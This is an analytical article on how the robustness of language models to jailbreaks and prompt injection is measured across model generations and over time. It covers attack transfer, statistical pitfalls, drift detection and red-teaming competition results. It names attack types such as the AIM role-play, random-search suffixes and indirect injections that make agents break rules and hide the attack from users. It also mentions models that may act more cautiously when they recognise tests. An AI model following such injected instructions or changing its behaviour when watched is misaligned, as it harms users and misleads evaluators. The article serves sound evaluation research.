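Attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were made for, but 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on other generations. Attacks from other generations succeeded 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, 4.5% to 6.7% on Gemma 3 and 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, they succeeded less often than plain requests with no attack. That comparison is rough because the mix of requests differs between the two tests, but attacks the search tuned on one generation seem to have been of little use on another.

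Testing Gemma 3 retrospectively with attacks developed on Gemma 2 would have made it look less vulnerable than Gemma 2, when a fresh search for attacks showed it was more vulnerable. The success rate of the Gemma 2 attacks would have fallen from 19.0% on Gemma 2 to less than 7% on Gemma 3.

A matrix can also indicate which of two models is harder to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. In later tests, attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. If attacks transfer in only one direction between two model versions, the version they were developed against is probably the more robust.

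Mitra's figures don't show whether the Gemma models follow this pattern, because each transfer rate covers the whole archive, including attacks that failed on the generation they came from. Of the attacks in Gemma 3's archive, 33.7% worked on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the working attacks carried over. Of the attacks in Gemma 4's archive, 12.3% worked on Gemma 4 and at most 6.7% on Gemma 3, so the share that carried over could be anywhere from zero to 54%. A matrix restricted to attacks that worked on their own generation would give the actual shares.

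Attacks transferred poorly between Gemma generations, perhaps partly because old prompts fit new versions poorly, as described earlier. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models in pairs and found that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two represented inputs more similarly. The four Gemma models differ in size, design and training, so they may be too dissimilar to share many working attacks.

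### The correction

The first version of *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026), from June 2026, reported different results. It counted every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack, so its attack success rate (ASR) was actually the non-refusal rate.

| | Version 1, June 2026 | Version 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
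| What counts as a success | Any non-refusal | A harmful non-refusal |
| Fresh attacks on Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Other generations' attacks on Gemma 3 | 44–46% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Other generations' attacks on Gemma 4 | 14–18% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Fresh copyright attacks, all generations | 100% | 15.7–34.3% |
| *p*-value, Gemma 2 against Gemma 3 | 0.030 | 0.10 |

According to version 2, the old criterion overstated harmful success by 2 to 3 times for fresh attacks and 6 to 16 times for transferred ones, so dividing every rate in version 1 by the same number would not correct them. The larger error, for transferred attacks, was also the more damaging one. In version 1, attacks from other generations seemed to work on Gemma 3 about two-thirds as often as fresh ones, which suggested that many weaknesses persist from one generation to the next. With the stricter criterion, they worked at most a fifth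 as often.

Version 1 also drew some conclusions that its own figures or those in version 2 contradict. It called Gemma 3 the easiest target for transferred attacks, although its figures for Gemma 1 were higher, at 49% to 52%. It also reported that archives from different generations succeeded on Gemma 3 with largely the same combinations of strategy, encoding and harm. The overlap between these sets of combinations was 66% to 75% in version 1 but 20% to 35% in version 2.

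Version 1 of the paper described the low transfer of attacks to Gemma 4 as a sign that the model's safety gains extended beyond known attacks. Version 2 calls this weaker evidence, because harmful transfer was low between all generations.

### Why three runs per model are too few

Version 1 reported that Gemma 2 was significantly safer than Gemma 1 (*p* = 0.032) and that Gemma 3 was significantly less safe than Gemma 2 (*p* = 0.030). Version 2 withdraws both claims. With three runs per model, a two-sided permutation test can't produce a *p*-value below 0.10.

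The test starts by supposing that two generations are equally easy to attack. In that case, the six success rates, three for each generation, would be equally likely to fall into the two groups in any arrangement. There are 20 ways to divide six numbers into two groups of three. The strongest possible evidence against Gemma 3 is that all three of its rates are higher than all three of Gemma 2's, which is what Mitra found. Only one of the 20 arrangements puts the three highest rates with Gemma 3. Another puts them with Gemma 2, and a two-sided test has to count that one too because it looks for a difference in either direction. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore

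$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{\binom{6}{3}}=\frac{2}{20}=0.10$$

Even if attacks had succeeded 90% of the time in every run on Gemma 3 and never on Gemma 2, the *p*-value would have been 0.10. The smaller *p*-values in version 1 came from a programming error. Because of rounding, the program failed to count some reorderings of the runs that matched the observed result.

With four runs per model, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.029, and with five it would be 2/252, or about 0.008. Mitra recommends at least five runs, which is also the fewest that could give a significant result after the usual correction for comparing all six pairs of generations. That correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0083.

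More runs would reduce only the uncertainty from chance in the search. Every run used the same weights, the same 400 starting requests and the same judge, so more runs wouldn't show whether another method or judge would rank the generations the same way.

### What survived

The ranking of the last three generations held after the correction. Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. It also had the highest rate when Mitra counted non-refusals and when the model received plain requests. The correction removed the evidence for the supposed improvement from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2, whose ASRs differ by only 2.3 points (*p* = 0.80).

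The judge remains a weak point. Mitra had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, check 52 stored responses to high-scoring attacks. Of the 46 that the original judge labelled harmful, the larger model also labelled 34 (74%) harmful. The two agreed on 18 of 21 for cybercrime but only 6 of 9 for misinformation and 5 of 10 for copyright. Almost all the successful attacks on Gemma 4 were in those last two categories, so Gemma 4's true ASR may be well below 12.3%, which would widen its gap with Gemma 3. But the sample is small and Mitra does not break it down by generation, so it can't be used to correct the ASRs with the judge-error formula.

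It is also unclear why Gemma 3 did worse. Each model in the study is larger than the one before, and Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images. Mitra suspects that the redesign for image input disrupted the model's safety training on text. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest ASR, so image input doesn't always make a model easy to attack. A different mix of training data or a change in the safety training could also explain the result.

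Greater capability may also have made Gemma 3 easier to attack. But if that were the main cause, Gemma 4 should have been the most vulnerable, because it has more than twice as many parameters. Mitra tested only one model from each generation. Running the search on several sizes within a generation would help separate the effect of size from the effects of the other changes.

### What a zero means without a positive control

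If an attack never succeeds on a new version, the version may be resistant or the attack may be bad. A positive control, which is a target the attack is already known to work on, helps to tell these apart. The tester runs the attack on it with the same software and judge. If the attack succeeds there but fails on the new version, a faulty test is a less likely explanation.

In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) gave AI agents simulated jobs, such as sending an invoice. The first attempt at each job timed out, and the error message contained an attacker's instructions, such as to send the invoice to a different address. Retinraj tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the older GPT-5.6 Luna, with 108 malicious messages each. None of the three models took or attempted an unsafe action.

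Because the older model never obeyed the attacks, the zeros on the newer models are weaker evidence of resistance. The test can't distinguish whether the three models were resistant or the attacks were weak. The task may also have been too easy, because its instructions told the agent step by step how to recover safely. Retinraj acknowledges that the attacks failed to establish a positive control. The study included GPT-5.6 Luna because it was still available, not because it was known to be vulnerable. Requests to two older GPT models and a Qwen model returned access errors.

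Retinraj ran a scripted control, a program that carried out the attacker's instructions. The scoring software detected 42 unauthorised actions and 12 duplicate ones in 72 malicious runs. This shows that the software could detect harm, but because the script always obeys, it can't show that a model would follow the attacker's instructions. In an earlier pilot, an older open model sent the invoice to the wrong address in both unprotected runs with an attack. That pilot covered only one task, and Retinraj did not rerun the model with the later attacks.

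More failures don't solve the problem. If the 108 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below 2.7% with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to these messages and tasks, and a well-designed attack might succeed far more often.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the value of a positive control as a formula. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the attack succeeds on a vulnerable model and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptably safe one. After *n* independent failures, the odds that the target is vulnerable change by a factor of

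$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, a single failure cuts the odds to a ninth. If *q*₀ is 0.85 instead, the same failure cuts them only to two thirds, because the attack usually works on safe models too. If the attack is so weak that both chances are close to zero, each failure multiplies the odds by a factor close to 1, so even a long series of failures barely changes them. Retinraj's results could be an example of this.

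A tester estimates *q*₁ by running the attack on a positive control. Kaur argues that testers can't weigh a failed attack without this number, and that almost no laboratory reports it. The estimate can still be too high for the new version. If that version recognises tests and behaves more cautiously in them, failed attacks on it are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

When counting *n* for the formula, Kaur treats an adaptive search as one trial, however many prompts it sends, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones. By this standard, the roughly 10,000 attacks in each of Mitra's runs count as one trial, and each Gemma model has had three trials.

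Mitra's study has its own positive controls because it ran the same search on all four generations of Gemma. In the chemical and biological weapons category, the search succeeded 13% of the time on Gemma 1 and 16% on Gemma 3 but never on Gemma 4, which is some evidence that Gemma 4 resists this method. The search also found no successful harassment attacks on Gemma 2, but it succeeded less than 6% of the time in that category on every generation. Gemma 2's zero might therefore mean that the model resists harassment requests, or only that this search is bad at finding such attacks.

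## Deployed systems observed over time

Testers can compare snapshots only if they know which version is running, and an alias or a product such as ChatGPT may not reveal that. Some researchers have instead sent the same prompts to one model name repeatedly. This records what users get, but it makes any change harder to explain.

### Attacks repeated every two weeks

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the jailbreak methods that need no access to a model's weights against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, every two weeks. Their paper, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, is the study behind the JailbreakRadar benchmark.

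On 16 February 2024, every attack on GPT-3.5 except PAIR abruptly became less successful. Jailbreaks written by people largely stopped working, as did most of those that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. GPTFuzzer and TAP, two of the automated methods described earlier, became only slightly less successful. The results for GPT-4 barely changed over the same period, with small declines for only two attacks, a role-play called Devmode v2 and the Base64 encoding.

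The break happened because OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 alias to the January 2024 snapshot that day. A change in the judge is an unlikely explanation, because the judge was GPT-4, and GPT-4's own results as a target were steady.

The reason the automated attacks remained effective is less clear, because the description of the biweekly test doesn't specify whether PAIR and TAP searched for new prompts on each date or reused old ones.

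### What small fluctuations can mean

After the switch, success rates on GPT-3.5 kept changing slightly even though the alias kept pointing to one snapshot. Chu and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was still updating the model, and they gave the same explanation for the small declines on GPT-4.

Chance could have produced changes of this kind. The study's main results give a spread for each attack, apparently the standard deviation over repeated runs, which is 5 percentage points for both Base64 and Devmode v2 on GPT-4. Two single runs on an unchanged model would then differ by up to 14 points (1.96 × √2 × 5) in 95% of cases. The main results cover 12 attacks that work without access to the weights. If the biweekly test included all 12, each date produced 24 success rates for the two models, and about one of them would move by more than its 95% range by chance from one date to the next. Averaging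 several runs on each date would reduce this noise.

The filters may also have changed, because a snapshot name fixes the model's weights but not the filters around them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that developers often respond to a newly reported attack by adding a filter or training against that attack. They argue that such unreported patches make meaningful comparisons nearly impossible. But a patch should cause a lasting fall in the success rate of particular attacks, while noise moves success rates in both directions. Most of the GPT-3.5 fluctuations therefore look like noise. A patch is a more plausible explanation for the declining success rates of two well-known attacks on GPT-4, though these declines are small enough that they could also be chance.

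The service itself can also fail. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models try to break into a deliberately insecure server, 100 times each, with the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's runs took about seven hours on the night of 26–27 March 2026. Its success rate at one of the tasks, an attack on the server's database, fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50 (*p* = 0.002). None of the other three models showed a trend over time.

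An earlier draft of the paper gave safety refusals as the cause, but the full logs indicated a problem with Anthropic's servers. Of the 1,135 calls to Claude, 91 had returned an overload error, and Erdem's software had recorded each of these as a refusal. Because every attack takes many calls, this 8% failure rate affected 42 of the 100 runs and cut 39 of them short.

Several details support this explanation. The errors came back in about half a second, while real responses took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude carried out four steps of the attack before the error appeared at the fifth, although the instructions hadn't changed. Other developers reported the same error that night, and Claude's next runs went normally once the errors stopped.

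A jailbreak test with the same fault would record an overloaded server as a fall in the ASR, so the model would suddenly seem safer. Chu and colleagues mention changes in the service's status as a possible cause of the fluctuations they observed. A tester can check for this by logging error codes and response times separately from refusals.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

The idea that a hosted model can change without its users knowing drew wide attention in the summer of 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including mathematics, programming and sensitive questions. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

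*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical essay, argued that the study had found changes in behaviour but no loss of capability. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, and all 500 numbers in the original test were. The essay reported a further test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, in which the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the original test used only primes, this change in guessing had appeared as a collapse in accuracy.

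A later version of the paper added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop in accuracy, from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, much as the essay had found, but the March version got most primes and most composites right. The choice of composites probably explains why the two analyses disagree about the March version. The essay excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. The March version could have recognised composites with small factors without being able to test numbers that had only large ones.

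The programming task raised a similar problem, because whether GPT-4 had improved or worsened depended on whether the formatting of its answers counted. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct answers rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions.

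Attack tests can go wrong in the same way if the judge's verdict depends on the form of a response. GPT-4's average response to sensitive questions fell from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it had started refusing with a one-line apology instead of an explanation. Chen and colleagues labelled these responses by hand, so style is less likely to have distorted their results. They asked 100 sensitive questions both plainly and with AIM, a role-play prompt that had the most votes on a large jailbreak website.

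| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

The fall from 78% to 31% is too large to be chance. But AIM is a single prompt, and as the most popular jailbreak on a public website, it is one of the first a developer would block. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become harder to attack in general. The small change on GPT-3.5 fits Shen and colleagues' finding that shared jailbreaks worked about equally well on its March and June snapshots.

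How much a model seems to change also depends on what the tester asks. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks daily or monthly, and according to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were below 5%. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### Detecting an unannounced change

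An outsider can't inspect a hosted model's weights, but can test whether its responses follow the same pattern as before. The simplest way is to send a fixed set of reference prompts regularly and count how many answers change. Some answers will change even if the model hasn't, because its output is generated partly at random, so the tester needs to know how often an unchanged version gives different answers to the same prompt.

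Chen and colleagues used opinion-poll questions to compare the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5. When they asked each snapshot the same questions twice, the March snapshot changed 2.8% of its answers and the June snapshot changed 7.0%. Between the two snapshots, 27% of the answers changed, far more than this random variation would explain.

A tester can detect a change of that size with few queries. Suppose the tester sends 20 such questions on two dates and raises an alarm if at least four answers differ. If the questions are independent and an unchanged model alters 7% of its answers, the tester would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the model has changed as much as GPT-3.5 did, the tester would detect the change 83% of the time, but smaller changes would take more questions to detect.

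In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) builds a method around a null test, which compares a model with itself. Kaplan first sampled the same model twice to measure the noise, then changed the model by known amounts to find the smallest shift the test could detect. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the model rather than the judge, so asking more questions would help more than using a better judge.

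None of the studies of deployed models that Kaplan reviews states how small a change it could detect. In one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Without a stated detection limit, it is hard to judge how much of that reversal could be noise.

Kaplan also found that, after training on harmful medical advice, a small model that reasons before answering gave almost the same answers as one trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved worse the more harmful examples it had been trained on. A tester who checks a hosted model at only one reasoning setting could therefore miss a change that appears at another.

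Harmless reference prompts can also miss changes in how a model responds to attacks. The November 2023 change to GPT-3.5 mainly affected jailbreak prompts, so someone who monitored the model with only plain questions could have missed it. A set of reference prompts for attack testing therefore needs to include some old jailbreaks and some harmless requests in the same format.

#### Comparing whole responses

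Counting changed answers works for multiple-choice questions, but free text is rarely identical twice. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a test of whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution. It measures how similar responses are within each set and between the two sets, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

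Here *x* and *x*′ are two responses to a prompt from the first set, *y* and *y*′ are two from the second, and *k* measures how similar two texts are, for example by the share of positions at which they have the same character. If responses from the same date agree on 70% of characters on average and responses from different dates agree on 60%, the result is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.2. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero. To estimate how far from zero it could be by chance, the tester can shuffle the responses between the two dates many times and recalculate it each time.

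The method needs only text responses, so it works on any hosted model, but someone must have collected responses from the old version while it was running. For open-weight models, the tester can generate those responses at any time from a local copy. *Model Equality Testing* used responses generated this way to audit commercial services that host such models.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one response per prompt from the hosted model. The tester ranks that response among about 100 responses from a local copy, using the probabilities that the local copy assigns. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly. The test saves paid queries but requires a local copy, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

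#### Tracking token probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one. Some APIs return a few of these probabilities with the text, and they contain much more information than the chosen word. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time before an update and 58% afterwards. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 9,500 of them on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the API returns the probabilities, a single response on each date could be enough, provided that the probability of "yes" normally varies by less than two points between identical requests.

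The log probabilities an API returns vary a little between identical requests, so a tester can't treat every difference as an update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses simple statistics to allow for this variation, and reports detecting changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). But many APIs don't return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) covers ordinary users who see only the text. The user records some answers at the start and compares later answers with them, using as few queries as possible to keep constant monitoring affordable. The method aims to detect changes such as fine-tuning, a new system prompt and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing power.

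A tester can't use a detector this sensitive to learn whether a model has become easier or harder to attack, because one step of fine-tuning would set it off and might have no effect on jailbreaks. The detector is more useful when it finds no change. If Chu and colleagues had monitored GPT-3.5 in this way and found no change after 16 February, their guess about continued updates would have become much less likely. Even then, they could have missed a change to a filter that reacts only to jailbreaks, unless their reference prompts included some.

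### After a version is retired

Once a provider retires a version, a tester can compare a new model only with the old one's published results, which depend heavily on who produced them. Chen and colleagues reported that the AIM jailbreak worked on 31% of questions on GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot. Chu and colleagues reported 62% for AIM on GPT-4, whose alias pointed to the same snapshot. The two teams used different questions and judges, and their results already differed widely without a jailbreak, at 5% and 38% respectively.

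Suppose a tester now runs AIM on a new model and gets 10%. The success rate has fallen by 21 points compared with the first figure, but by 52 points compared with the second. While the old snapshot is available, the tester can measure the change directly by running both models with the same questions and judge. The last chance for outsiders to do this is during the notice period OpenAI gives before shutting a model down.

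In the dispute over prime numbers, the essay could include a test on composite numbers because OpenAI still offered both snapshots of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI has since shut down the March snapshot, so nobody outside the company can now run such a test on it. Outsiders also can't rerun the first part of the biweekly series, because it used GPT-3.5's June 2023 snapshot, which OpenAI has shut down too.

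Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and responses, and Erdem published the logs that exposed the server errors. But such records contain only responses to prompts that someone thought to try at the time. Testers can't use them to learn how an old version would have responded to an attack invented later, which they need to know to separate the effect of better models from that of ageing attacks.

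A provider that keeps a retired version's weights can still run such tests. Outsiders would have to rely on the provider's account of the results unless it gave them access, for example by running prompts for them.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

Five of the eight models that Chu and colleagues attacked have open weights, so testers who have copies can repeat those experiments with any judge and add new attacks. Kaplan published results on one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, as late as October 2026. Open-weight models are therefore the best basis for a long series of tests, although they may not be typical of the commercial systems most people use.

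The weaknesses of these models also last, because a developer can release a safer successor but can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. The most successful method in the benchmark adds a string of characters found by random search to a ready-made prompt. It worked on 88% of questions for both Llama 2 and Llama 3 and on nearly all for Vicuna, another open model. Anyone who still runs those models without extra filters is as exposed to that attack as users were when the study appeared.

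The copies in use may also differ from those researchers tested. A hosting company may quantise the weights, and businesses often fine-tune models. Kaplan found that training on harmful medical advice made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and cites earlier work in which training on even harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Test results for the original weights therefore apply to a modified copy only if the modification didn't change its resistance to harmful requests.

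## Trend claims in reports by institutes and developers

Most trend claims that reach policymakers and the press come from government institutes and model developers. These testers often have access that academics lack, and some have recruited hundreds of outside attackers. They also tend to publish fewer details than academics do, so their claims can be hard to check even when true.

### Expert time as a measure

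The most striking figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing and covers models released up to October 2025. It compares two leading AI systems, released six months apart, which the institute does not name. On each system, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The requests all concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute gives these results:

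| | Model A | Model B, six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Attack used | Publicly known | New and complex |
| Success rate of that attack | 98% | 89% |

The attack success rate alone would not have shown most of this difference, because the two systems complied about equally often once the expert had a working attack. Expert time measures how much work it took to develop a working attack, which makes it useful when every system can eventually be jailbroken. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

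However, the 10 minutes for model A leave out the time spent inventing the attack, because the expert used one that someone else had already published. On model B, the expert had to invent one. If the published attack took five hours to invent, the total effort for the two models would differ by much less than the 40-fold difference the institute reports. Model B was still better protected on the day of the test, because an attacker could no longer just copy a known method. But anyone who obtains the new attack can reuse it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

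Luck matters too, if each time comes from a single search. Suppose two systems are equally hard to attack, and an expert has the same chance of a breakthrough in every minute of work. The chance that the search on the second system takes at least *r* times as long as the search on the first is then

$$P\left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}\ge r\right)=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. Luck alone would produce a ratio that large about 2% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation for the institute's result. But luck would produce a fourfold increase 20% of the time, so a tester who ran one search per version and found one would have learned very little.

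The attackers also change between tests. A team that spends two years breaking models develops better ideas and software, which shortens its later times and hides part of any improvement in the models' defences. A team that has already worked with one developer may also break that developer's next system sooner than a rival's. To compare two times, a reader needs to know who the attackers were, what tools they had and what they already knew about the target. The institute's comparison identifies the attacker only as an expert red-teamer, meaning someone who attacks systems to test them.

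Computer Weekly also overstated the finding when it reported that the time had risen from minutes to hours "across multiple model generations". The comparison involved only two systems, and readers can't tell whether model B is model A's successor or even comes from the same developer.

### Developers' effort or better models?

Xander Davies, whose team at the institute carries out these tests, presented the same comparison in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He called time a "pretty rough metric" and gave further figures that show uneven progress. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

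The 30-fold gap within that one model is nearly as large as the gap between models A and B. If model B's resistance varied as much by subject, breaking it on other subjects would have taken about 14 minutes, hardly longer than the 10 minutes on model A. The choice of subject can therefore determine whether a test shows a large improvement or almost none.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to developers' effort, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations and training aimed at particular attacks. He sees little evidence that models have become harder to break just by becoming more capable. The difference between subjects supports this view, because the same model is equally capable for every kind of request. But some of that difference may come from the subjects themselves, since, as the institute points out, requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without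 hindering legitimate users.

His other evidence is a weak relation between capability and robustness in a public competition.

### The Gray Swan competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as managing medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 succeeded, including at least one against every model in every job.

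About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but the paper reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by the number of user sessions, which can contain several attempts. The ASR was 5.7% when participants talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, the hidden instructions that agent hijacking relies on.

OpenAI's o3 was added late. According to the paper, this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, because participants had already learned what worked on other models. Measurements of expert time have the same problem, since practice makes the later target look weaker.

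Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks to form the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most broke them in nearly all scenarios.

The UK institute compared the models' robustness to these attacks with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The *R*² was 0.097, so differences in capability account for about 10% of the differences in robustness. A later Gray Swan competition gave almost the same result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA score and ASR across 13 models, which gives an *R*² of 0.096.

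With so few models, though, the second result is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so more capable models could be much harder to attack or even slightly easier. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, ASR fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. The results of the competitions are compatible with Davies's explanation but can't confirm it, because neither competition measured how much effort each developer put into security.

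### The decline in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts how often prompt injection succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. It concludes that the reported success rate has been falling but remains relatively high. An update to the previous edition (2025) had already presented the decline as a sign that methods for training models to resist attacks were improving.

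The chart's points probably come from the same test. Its caption describes them as figures from AI developers but lists the Gray Swan paper, as cited by Anthropic in 2025, as the source. If all the points come from the ART benchmark, the models faced the same attacks and the same number of attempts, which is much better than combining each developer's own tests.

But the caption also describes each rate as measured "shortly after release", which can't be right for the oldest models if the attacks come from ART. The competition took place in March and April 2025, so models from May 2024 must have been tested at least ten months after release. The newest models came out several months after the competition, so participants had developed the attacks on older models, and developers had had time to respond to them.

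If the attacks do come from ART, they were developed after the oldest models but before the newest ones. The decline could then come from better models, ageing attacks or both.

The benchmark's own paper compared the robustness of 19 models with their release dates and reached a much less optimistic conclusion, finding only limited progress. It appeared in July 2025, before the newest models in the chart came out. Both conclusions could be right if most of the decline came from those newest models, but the age of the attacks also matters most for them.

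### Comparing one competition with the next

Dziemian and colleagues report on the same competition that CAISI's study covers, the one on attacks that transfer from more robust models to less robust ones. They found attack success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look like a large improvement on the 27.1% for indirect attacks in the earlier competition.

Most of the comparison is invalid because the later competition's success rate is calculated per attempt rather than per session. Measured per attempt, the rate was 3.4% in the earlier competition and 3.2% in the later one. Even these figures aren't comparable, because the tasks had changed. In the later competition, participants could use only indirect attacks, which had previously worked better than direct ones. But in most scenarios they also had to make the agent hide the attack from its user,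 which is harder than making it misbehave.

In a more controlled comparison, Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition.

Selection favours Gemini 3 Pro here, because some of the attacks were included for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this can't explain the whole difference. With nine attacks for each of 41 scenarios, at most 369 came from the older model. Even if all 369 worked on it again, the remaining attacks must have succeeded about 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with at most about 19% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model did resist this set better, although a new search might have found other attacks that worked on it.

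Many of the attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model that each had originally succeeded against. This is to be expected, because the attacks were chosen for having worked once.

Gray Swan plans to use new scenarios and the latest models each time it repeats the competition. This keeps the attacks current, but scores from different rounds won't show a trend on their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, so readers need to know which round a score came from to interpret it.

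### How system cards present predecessors

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. The card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with rivals on an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the following success rates for an attacker with 15 attempts.

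| Developer | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 16.5% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate fell from 0.5% on Opus 4.8 to 0.2% on Opus 5, so the improvement doesn't depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. OpenAI's newer model did hardly any better than its predecessor. On this test, whether models are becoming harder to attack depends on the developer.

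Anthropic may have had an advantage on this benchmark. After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. If the benchmark contains similar attacks, a developer that trained on the ones it received would do better on the benchmark than against unfamiliar attacks.

The comparison is good if Anthropic reran Opus 4.8 with the attacks it used on Opus 5. If it took the Opus 4.8 score from an earlier system card, some of the fall could come from a different round of attacks.

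A low success rate for existing attacks can also be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) first tested web-browsing agents with fixed prompt injections, which succeeded on 2.05% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 0.49% with GPT-5.5. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the text in response to the agent, the rates rose to 30.7% for Sonnet 5 and 65.2% for GPT-5.5, reversing the models' ranking.

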